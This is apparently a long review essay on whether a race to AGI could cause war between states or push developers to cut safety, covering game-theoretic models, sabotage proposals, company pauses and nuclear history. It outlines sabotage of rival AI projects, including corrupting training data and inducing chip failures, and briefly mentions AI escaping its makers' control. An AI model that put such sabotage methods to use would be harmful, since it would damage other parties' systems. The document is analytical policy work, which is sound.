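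In a chapter in the RAND and Perry World House collection, written thirty years after his original paper, Fearon argues that AGI would not end nuclear deterrence, because a disarming strike would involve thousands of steps that nobody could test together, and the target would have many ways to respond. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Russia could put its missile submarines in Lake Baikal, and the United States in Lake Superior. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

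He compares a war between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which governments bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state that cares enough can outbid a strong one. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

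If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed laggard can safely let its rival pull ahead, and the commitment problem largely disappears between nuclear powers. His argument seems strong on invasion and conquest, but some of his remedies would themselves cause alarm. A government that hid bombs in a rival's cities to preserve its deterrent would look much like one preparing to attack. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore the ability to retaliate may be dangerous, and he worries more about two frightened governments in a crisis than about a planned first strike.

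Nuclear deterrence also leaves room for smaller attacks, such as sabotage. Mueller expects the American and Chinese arsenals to discourage large-scale bombing of either country's AI industry. But he thinks there must be some level of limited or ambiguous attack that would carry little risk of a nuclear response, and that neither side can be sure what that level is.

### Hidden programmes and mistaken attacks

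Both states in the worked example know exactly when the breakthrough will come, but real governments would have to guess. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that power shifts large and fast enough to cause a war usually come from a deliberate decision to arm, such as by building nuclear weapons. A rival that can see the programme can threaten to attack, and the threat should stop the programme without a war. But when such programmes are hard to detect, a state may try to arm in secret, and its rival may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro used this reasoning to explain the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

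The worked example shows how easily a worried government might make this mistake. Suppose that war costs each side 1, and that the declining state isn't sure whether a breakthrough is coming. If none comes, the balance of power stays as it is, and the two sides can split the savings from peace evenly, which gives the declining state 7. If one comes, the most it can get from peace is 3.7. Fighting is worth 6 in both cases. The declining state therefore does better to attack if it puts the chance of a breakthrough above about 30 per cent. At 40 per cent, it would attack even though it believed that a breakthrough probably wasn't coming. If war cost each side 2, it would need to be about 83 per cent sure of a breakthrough.

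Such errors are easy to make about AI because outsiders find its progress hard to measure. Company announcements are a poor guide because, as Mueller points out, those seeking investment have strong incentives to promise enormous changes. A foreign intelligence service may believe these promises and, if the company's own government plays them down, may suspect that government of hiding something.

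### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

Debs and Monteiro's reasoning also suggests a way to keep the peace. If a threat of attack can stop a visible weapons programme, it might stop a visible AI project too. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, built a plan around this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025).

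*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that governments will feel threatened by a rival's attempt to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may dominate everyone else. If it loses control, everyone may suffer. Each power would therefore prepare to disable the other's project, and each would hold back from building superintelligence because it expected the other to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

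The threats would escalate in steps. Spies would begin by reading the developers' messages and breaking into their devices. Hackers or insiders might then corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performed worse than expected. Training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, so the victim might never detect it. If covert methods failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unconnected with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that missiles would probably be unnecessary.

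They also claim that this is already the default, and that governments only have to recognise it. American and Chinese companies have kept training more capable models since 2025. The threat has evidently not deterred them, though perhaps no government has yet thought a project close enough to dominance to justify an attack.

#### Can governments see the projects, and reach them?

A government can deter only the projects it knows about. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage at first, and expect the danger of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections later. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. This is a serious problem because unreliable intelligence could lead to the mistaken attacks that Debs and Monteiro described. Inspections would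 help, but the two sides would have to agree on them before a crisis.

The projects also have to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a leader couldn't easily protect its data centres by burying them. Construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could interfere during it. Adding many more chips later would be prohibitively difficult. To keep the threat effective, they want the great powers to agree not to fortify such sites, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

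The RAND essay replies that neither country could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mueller adds that the American industry is large, has a lot of duplication and is mostly privately owned, so the US government could not easily keep it vulnerable even if it wanted to. Nuclear rivals became vulnerable to each other mainly because missile defence is physically difficult, and there may be no equally reliable physical limit to keep AI rivals vulnerable.

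*Superintelligence Strategy* gives a partial answer, since a hacker can spoil a training run without destroying hundreds of buildings. But spoiling a run only delays the project. If training times kept halving every nine months, as they have for models of GPT-2's standard, a project that lost nine-tenths of its computing power and rebuilt none of it could make up the loss in about two and a half years. If research went ten times as fast, it would take about three months.

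#### Where is the line, and what happens after it?

A threat works best if the other side knows what would provoke it. Hendrycks and colleagues would spare data centres that run ordinary consumer services and disable only destabilising projects. They most fear AI research that no longer needs people. But companies are automating their research gradually, and according to the RAND essay there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Two governments could disagree about whether the same laboratory had crossed the line. A precise line would also have a drawback because, as Mueller observes, an opponent can safely stop just short of a clearly marked red line.

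Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a wider war. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities. Yet they praise covert attacks for leaving few signs of intrusion, which conflicts with their aim of preventing misunderstanding. A leader that can't tell sabotage from bad luck won't learn the intended lesson, and might also blame a rival for an ordinary failure.

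Even successful sabotage would have to be repeated. Suppose that one operation a year postpones the breakthrough in the worked example, so that the declining state keeps a share of 0.7 a year. If war costs each side 1, sabotage beats war only if each operation costs less than a tenth of the year's benefit. Powell describes a similar choice, which troubled President Eisenhower in 1953, between paying for deterrence forever and fighting once. The risk of escalation adds up too. If each operation has a 2 per cent chance of starting a war, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 18 per cent.

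The threat of sabotage is in one respect more believable than its critics allow. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might accept damage to both sides' AI projects, since the leader would lose the more valuable one. A leader therefore can't prevent sabotage just by promising to sabotage the rival's project in return, and may have to threaten something worse.

The scheme looks plausible as a way to delay a few very large projects that everyone can see. It looks much weaker against a project that is spread over many sites or advances mainly through better algorithms.

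#### Protecting the projects instead

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take almost the opposite approach in a RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Their aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

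In the worked example, if resilience cut the declining state's chance of success today from 0.7 to 0.45, fighting now would be worth 3.5, less than the 3.7 that peace is worth, so the declining state would not attack. But it would still fall behind and be subject to whatever the leader chose to do. Resilience makes an attack on the leader less likely but leaves dominance possible, whereas threatened sabotage is meant to prevent dominance but carries some risk of war.

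Protection also takes time to build, so a laggard that saw a leader moving its best computers underground might attack before the move was finished. If both powers became harder to disable at about the same pace, neither would have this reason to attack early.

### Is the wait for AGI more dangerous than the race?

The RAND and Perry World House collection opens with a disagreement about speed. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI arrives when no government knows what the others can do. She points out that the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other between 1945 and 1962, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that quick, fairly open progress would be safer than slow, secret progress. She also hopes governments could use AGI to forecast how a blockade or sanctions might escalate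 before trying them.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, sees the speed of change as the danger. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop the idea of mutual assured destruction, set up hotlines and get used to talking to each other's militaries. With AI, he argues, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might then feel compelled to strike on incomplete evidence. Brundage also warns of a *flash war*, in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other so fast that the fighting escalates out of control before anyone understands it.

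Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, but Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage's date is closer to right, the long wait that Kreps fears may never happen.

Her argument also combines openness with speed, but openness would reduce mistaken attacks, while speed would make the commitment problem worse. The two states in the worked example have no secrets from each other and still go to war, because the change comes too fast for one to compensate the other. An excellent forecasting tool that correctly predicted the declining state's odds would fall from 0.7 to 0.2 would confirm the case for attacking.

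Kreps makes a better point about duration. If the murky period carries a 5 per cent chance of a mistaken attack each year, the chance over twenty years is 64 per cent. At 20 per cent a year, the chance over two years is only 36 per cent. A short period of danger can therefore be safer overall, even if the risk in each month is higher. A slow and open transition would be best, but rivals have reasons to avoid it. Kreps notes that a state which opens its programme may be at a disadvantage if its rival keeps its own secret.

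### What leaders believe about AGI

A government will attack only if it wants to and thinks the attack would work. Mueller stresses that both conditions depend on what leaders believe. They may attack because they wrongly think a rival is about to achieve dominance, or hold back because they fail to notice a real bid for it. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines which conditions would increase the pressure to attack. The newsletter Import AI concluded from the paper that a preventive attack becomes more likely as leaders take the power of AI more seriously, so people who warn governments about AGI may be adding to the danger. Keeping governments ignorant would hardly be safer, since they might learn the truth suddenly in the middle of a crisis.

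RAND's researchers generally think that war is unlikely. In July 2025, Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues published an article titled *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Mueller's main evidence is that wars between states are rare, especially in the past eighty years, although hostility between governments is common. Leaders also tend to avoid risks they recognise as large. However, a LessWrong essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's two reasons for war to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk, mostly because of the commitment problem.

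The historical record supports Mueller on slow shifts in power, which make up most of the cases. It offers much less guidance on shifts completed within months, the kind Powell's argument is about.

The leader might also attack. Mueller adds that a state that had already built AGI might strike its rivals to keep them from catching up. Gubrud had a similar fear about a state with a head start in weapons production.

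Fear of accidents could encourage either cooperation or sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games. When he adds dangers that would harm everyone, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intended, the players may have reason to cooperate in limiting the technology's spread. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same fear to make sabotage more likely. A laggard that thinks its rival might lose control of a superintelligent system has a reason to stop the project, even if it believes the rival's promises of good behaviour.

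## Does a close race or a clear lead put more pressure on safety?

Even if no government attacks another, a race could cause a disaster through haste. A state can finish sooner by skipping some tests of its new technology. If its AI or self-replicating machines then got out of control, the harm could reach the winner, the loser and countries that never joined the race.

The atomic bomb is the usual example. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, say that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the American government to wait for more calculations. They think the government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany's bomb project had got. There must have been other reasons too, because Germany surrendered two months before the first test in July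 1945. A project that begins as a race may continue at the same pace after the rival has dropped out.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later work starts from. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster, which harms every team equally.

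Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, so even his enmity towards Nazi Germany was below 1.

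When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader has to work out how careful it can be without tempting the laggard to overtake. Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by d and chooses safety s. To win, the laggard would have to choose a safety level slightly below s − d. Winning would then be worth about s − d to it, since that is the chance that its AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The laggard therefore gives up if (1 − e) × s is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d / e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is d / e, capped at 1.

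For example, suppose the two teams are fully hostile and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the laggard could win by choosing just under 0.1. It would overtake, because it prefers a roughly 10 per cent chance of success to none. If the leader chose 0.2, the laggard could win only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain and so be no better for it than losing. The leader therefore settles at 0.2 and wins, with an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.4 and cut the risk to 60 per cent. With a lead of 1, even a leader facing a fully hostile rival can take every precaution and still win.

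In this model, an exact tie between fully hostile teams is the worst case and a clear lead is the safest. A clear lead might frighten a rival into a preventive attack, but it also gives the leader time to be careful.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum. The table uses their formulas for fully hostile teams and a maximum of 4.

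| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Only its own capability | 8 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Everyone's capability | 23 per cent | 45 per cent |

Adding teams raises the risk mainly because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. The average gap between them is 1.33 with two teams and 0.67 with five. But adding teams lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than haste. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. With a maximum capability of 10, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

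*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which an industry with a fixed pool of resources spends more of the pool on speed when it splits into more developers.

More surprisingly, the risk can rise when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. But with less hostility, openness can reduce the risk. If enmity and the maximum capability are both 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities run a 67 per cent risk, compared with 78 per cent if each knows only its own.

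These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure capability and safety on a common scale. The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Its most reassuring result, that a clear lead removes the danger, depends on this assumption.

### What luck changes

Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of the 2013 model but gave the weaker performer some chance of winning. A team whose score is ahead by k wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × k)), where m measures how decisive small leads are. A team ahead by 0.2 wins 60 per cent of the time when m is 2, 77 per cent when m is 6 and 98 per cent when m is 20.

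They expect m to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high once the remaining steps are clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates were good enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and the Americans had begun to work faster and in secret. This fits the model, though the spread of the war would explain the secrecy just as well.

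Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. In a case with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was more dangerous than private information when m was above about 6, and less dangerous when m was below that. The warning from Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge makes hostile races worse therefore applies mainly when a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

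Luck also affects how much a lead can improve safety. The table compares the two models for a pair of fully hostile teams that know each other's capability, with m set to 6 in the model with luck.

| Lead in capability | Risk if the higher score always wins | Leader's safety with luck | Laggard's safety with luck | Risk with luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 per cent | 0.33 | 0.33 | 67 per cent |
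| 0.2 | 80 per cent | 0.41 | 0.28 | 64 per cent |
| 0.5 | 50 per cent | 0.58 | 0.23 | 52 per cent |
| 1 | 0 per cent | 0.95 | 0.20 | 19 per cent |

Close races become less dangerous, because a team that drops its precautions may still lose and so has less reason to drop them. But a lead of 1 no longer removes the danger. The leader is now very careful, but the laggard takes few precautions and wins about 18 per cent of the time, which accounts for about three-quarters of the remaining risk. This risk is absent from the 2013 model, where the laggard takes no precautions under full enmity but never wins.

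The danger also grows if the loser's work can cause a disaster too, for example if both sides test risky prototypes. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that each side is then less careful, because its precautions slow it down but only partly determine the shared risk. If fully hostile rivals don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses about half as much safety when both sides' precautions matter equally as when only the winner's matter.

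### When the laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. Its central problem is the laggard, a state that may deploy out of desperation because it is behind. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one. But if the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys the technology while still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

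The second case reverses the 2013 result. A state that expects to be at its enemy's mercy has little to lose, so it has reason to gamble if it is strong enough to have some chance of success. A weak state has no such chance and gains nothing by adding to the danger. A state that has drawn level has less reason to gamble because it has a position worth protecting.

This makes it hard to judge policies that hold a rival back, such as American limits on chip exports to China. The limits could encourage China to take more risks if they left it a little behind and very hostile, but could reduce the danger if they left it too far behind to compete. A leader might do better to offer its rival other discoveries in return for giving up the risky technology. *The IAEA Solution* studies this kind of exchange.

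Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also warn that safety research can partly offset its own benefit, because states that had avoided a dangerous technology may start to use it once it becomes somewhat safer. Suppose research cuts the chance of disaster from 20 to 10 per cent for each state that uses the technology, but raises the chance that a state uses it from 40 to 90 per cent. The overall risk from that state then rises from 8 to 9 per cent.

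### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Two rivals might both prefer a slower race. Whether they could agree on one depends on what each would gain by racing while the other held back.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two similar countries that each choose between a normal programme and an accelerated one. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country that does not accelerate while its rival does wins with probability x, which is less than one-half.

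Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent. Winning is worth 8 more than losing, so the improvement is worth 2. The table shows what one country can expect if the shared cost is 1 or 3. The last row gives the illustrative payoffs from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against an American race for superintelligence.

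| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND model, shared cost of 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| RAND model, shared cost of 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A country gets 7 from racing alone and 6 from mutual restraint, so each races even if it is sure that the other won't. Both end up with 5. In the other two rows, racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman call this a *trust dilemma*, and the RAND report calls it a coordination game. Each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race.

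In the RAND model, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than the shared cost, c, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. A country should hold back if the probability that its rival will also hold back is at least (0.5 − x) × (A − B) divided by c. This threshold is two-thirds with a shared cost of 3 and 10 per cent with a shared cost of 20. By the same reasoning, it is about 11 per cent with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs.

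In a trust dilemma, governments mainly need a way to check that the other side is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint, so the payoffs also have to change, for example through a penalty for racing.

If the countries make the choice repeatedly, each can threaten to race forever after the other breaks its word. Abraham and colleagues show that this can sustain restraint as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. The threat works if that chance is below 50 per cent in their example with a shared cost of 1 and equal profits along the way whatever the countries do. Above that, a country that cheats will probably win or lose before the punishment matters. They hold the chance constant, but it would presumably rise as the technology advanced, so an arrangement that worked for years might fail as AGI gets close.

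#### Why Katzke and Futerman think racing pays so little

Governments that favour racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing worse. A system that could defeat every army would be disastrous for its own country if it escaped control. It would probably have to improve extremely fast to get so far ahead before rivals could react, leaving little time to develop controls. They also warn of a preventive war and of a coup by the few people who ran the system.

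This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a decisive advantage but treats the danger as minor, but it doesn't prove that governments are in a trust dilemma, because they will act on the dangers they believe in. A president who trusted the country's engineers might estimate the shared harm at 1 when it was really 20. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

They give an example in which racing is rational. An American government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. It regards Chinese dominance as equally bad, so it goes ahead. If inspections cut the chance of China building it to 5 per cent, the American government would do better to wait.

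Both papers assume that a country should race if its rival is already racing. In the RAND model, this follows from the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues note that changing that assumption could change the strategies. If a second reckless project added harm greater than its gain of 2, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that raced.

### When would a leader pause?

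Those two models treat the rivals as equals. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state can be ahead. Each state can pause or race, and racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level, both race unless they consider a catastrophe much worse than losing. When the gap is wider, the leader may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. If both fear a catastrophe enough, both pause.

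The 15 per cent is based on surveys in which AI researchers disagreed widely, so the exact boundaries between these outcomes mean little. But the unequal case supports the concern in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the leader's caution protects everyone only if the laggard is cautious too.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about the laggard. They model two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no risk while the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster that would end both companies' profits could happen at any moment. Even if the company then pauses, the risk lasts until safety research catches up.

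When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, only a cautious pattern lasts, in which the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond the safe level and waits while the laggard continues at full speed. The laggard's speed adds no danger, because only the most advanced system is dangerous. If the laggard catches up near the safe level, both slow down. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, depending on what each company expects of the other.

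Suppose two companies' profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both race and 10 per cent if both slow to the pace of safety research. Both do better by slowing down if racing carries a risk of disaster above roughly 10 per cent a year. Even then they may race, because a company that speeds up alone also takes business from the other.

The laggard is harmless in this model because it can't build anything more dangerous than the leader already has. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard can choose a riskier technology than the leader uses. Which assumption fits AI depends largely on whether a weaker system built carelessly would be more dangerous than a stronger one built with care. If a laggard copied one of the leader's old designs without the later fixes, the result might still be dangerous.

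Secrecy has a different effect here than in the 2013 model. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies are less likely to slow down together if each can hide its newest systems until release, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. In the 2013 model, teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use information only to see how close the race is. When rivals can respond to each other over time, they can also use information to notice cheating and respond to it.

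### Would racers give up nearly all their safety?

In the 2013 model, two fully hostile teams in an exact tie would take no precautions. In the unpublished article *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to reach very low levels of safety, because all of them would have better options. For example, they could decide at random which of them should drop out, or enforce an agreement on one part of the work, such as publishing safety research.

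In the 2013 model, teams can gain by drawing lots instead of racing. If tied teams race without precautions, disaster is certain and each gets 0. If they toss a coin and the winner proceeds alone with every precaution, each has an even chance of success, worth 0.5. If one team leads by 0.2, racing gives the leader 0.2 and the laggard nothing, while a lottery that the leader wins 60 per cent of the time would give them 0.6 and 0.4.

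But the loser of the draw would still have its researchers and computers, and a reason to use them. Powell's lottery between two armed states has the same weakness. Ord's argument is stronger for companies than for governments, because companies can sign a contract and ask a court to enforce it. But even companies might have trouble proving that a competitor had stopped.

Luck is another reason to doubt that racers would cut safety almost to zero. In the model used by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two fully hostile teams that are tied and know each other's capability choose a safety level of 2 / m, up to a maximum of 1, where m is higher when luck matters less. When m is 2, both teams take every precaution. The level falls to 0.1 only when m reaches 20, and a team ahead by 0.2 then wins 98 per cent of the time. Safety would therefore approach zero only if a small lead almost settled the contest.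 But even a safety level of 0.5 would mean an even chance of disaster, so the race could still be far too dangerous even if Ord is right about the lowest levels.

### How people behave in simulated races

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on 338 people recruited online. Each played one of two companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, a safe choice moved the player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had made unsafe choices might lose all their earnings. For a winner who had made the unsafe choice in every round, the chance of losing them was 10, 60 or 90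 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that personal attitudes to risk would matter. The results supported neither prediction. The clearest pattern they found afterwards was that players copied their opponents. Among players who were level and had just chosen safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe.

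The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to make more unsafe choices, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also applied to pairs who had both just chosen safe. Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimate pointed slightly the other way. The experiment offers some evidence that one player's haste encourages the other's, but little about whether people would endanger everyone to win, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

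Role-playing games come closer to an international crisis. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies while the technology advances. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 account of these games in which Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that states in second place regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Katzke and Futerman also use the games to argue that racing states might take quicker and more dangerous routes to superintelligence. Players can find moves that a simple model leaves out, but the designers decide how dangerous the technology is and how much the winner gains. Players may also take risks with an imaginary country that they would not take with their own.

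### What can company pauses show about states?

AI companies provide evidence from a real race. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the 2013 model, where a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The policy has the same weakness, because if several closely matched companies adopted it, none would have to pause.

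Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training during 2026, while competing closely. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for this if the companies thought the danger was high. The companies also had more ordinary reasons to pause. A company whose AI causes serious damage may face lawsuits, new regulations and the loss of customers and staff, even if its rivals suffer nothing. Pausing only part of the work also costs less than stopping altogether. The pauses show that restraint is possible in a close race, but not that a company would stop all its work for a year while a rival carried on.

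Statements by company leaders are weaker evidence. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of other American AI companies soon supported him. They could all sincerely want a slower race and still keep racing, as players do in a prisoner's dilemma.

Governments differ from companies in ways that could make them either more or less careful. In a disaster, a company would lose its future profits, while a government could lose citizens. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies counted the harm to society as well as their own losses. A government has more reason to count that harm, at least within its own borders. It can also order every developer in the country to slow down, which no single company can do.

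Unlike a company, a government can't ask a higher authority to make its rival slow down too, and it may fear defeat much more. A government that loses the race might fear for its independence, while a losing company can usually sell other products and its shareholders may own part of the winner. Rendall and colleagues think officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind unacceptable.

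The 2013 model's scale shows how they might reach that decision. Suppose a state is sure to win if it races, barring disaster, and sure to lose without a disaster if it doesn't. Racing with a probability q of disaster is worth 1 − q, and losing is worth 1 − e, where e is the state's enmity, so the state races whenever q is less than e. At a 15 per cent risk of disaster, company directors with an enmity of 0.1 would refuse to race, while a government with an enmity of 0.5 would race.

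## What does the record of nuclear monopoly, nuclear parity and past arms races show?

The history of nuclear weapons provides the best evidence of how much real governments fear defeat and how much they fear disaster, which models of racing cannot show. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, the one modern case of a state having a revolutionary weapon to itself. The Soviet Union then took about thirty years to match the American arsenal. Political scientists have also used the much larger number of wars fought with ordinary weapons since 1816 to study whether equal or unequal rivals fight more often.

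### Four years with the only bomb

The United States had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, rising from six to 235. Either way, the arsenal was weak by later standards. By the official figures, the 170 bombs had a combined power of about four megatons (millions of tons of TNT), less than a third of the power of one hydrogen device the United States tested in 1954.

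The United States had a nuclear monopoly without a decisive advantage, and American planners doubted that their atomic bombs could win a war. Holloway recounts in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that in May 1949 a committee told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan that the chiefs approved that December assumed that the Western Allies could not hold Western Europe, even with atomic bombing. They would try to keep Britain and North Africa, then fight their way back onto the continent much as they had in 1944. The surviving Soviet evidence is patchy, but it suggests that Stalin's planners expected a similar war.

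### What the monopoly did and did not obtain

President Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. In July 1948, after Soviet forces had cut the land routes to West Berlin, he hinted at a nuclear threat by sending B-29 bombers to Europe, although those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Holloway thinks the American nuclear monopoly gave the United States the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. He also thinks it made Stalin more careful about risking war.

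The American nuclear monopoly did not make Stalin give way. The Americans expected him to be more flexible at the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, but he told his diplomats to be stubborn because he feared that one concession would invite more demands. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 and in China in 1949. The Soviet Union also rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy.

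The American nuclear lead started a race almost at once. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin signed the order for a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. The lead did not provoke a preventive Soviet attack, but this is only mildly reassuring about other lopsided rivalries. Although Soviet troops could have marched into Western Europe, they could not reach the American laboratories and factories that made the bombs. A lagging power with long-range missiles or skilled hackers might be able to reach its rival's facilities.

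### Why the Americans did not strike first

Talk of preventive war came mostly from the side that was ahead. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea became widespread in the United States after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was more open, and argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

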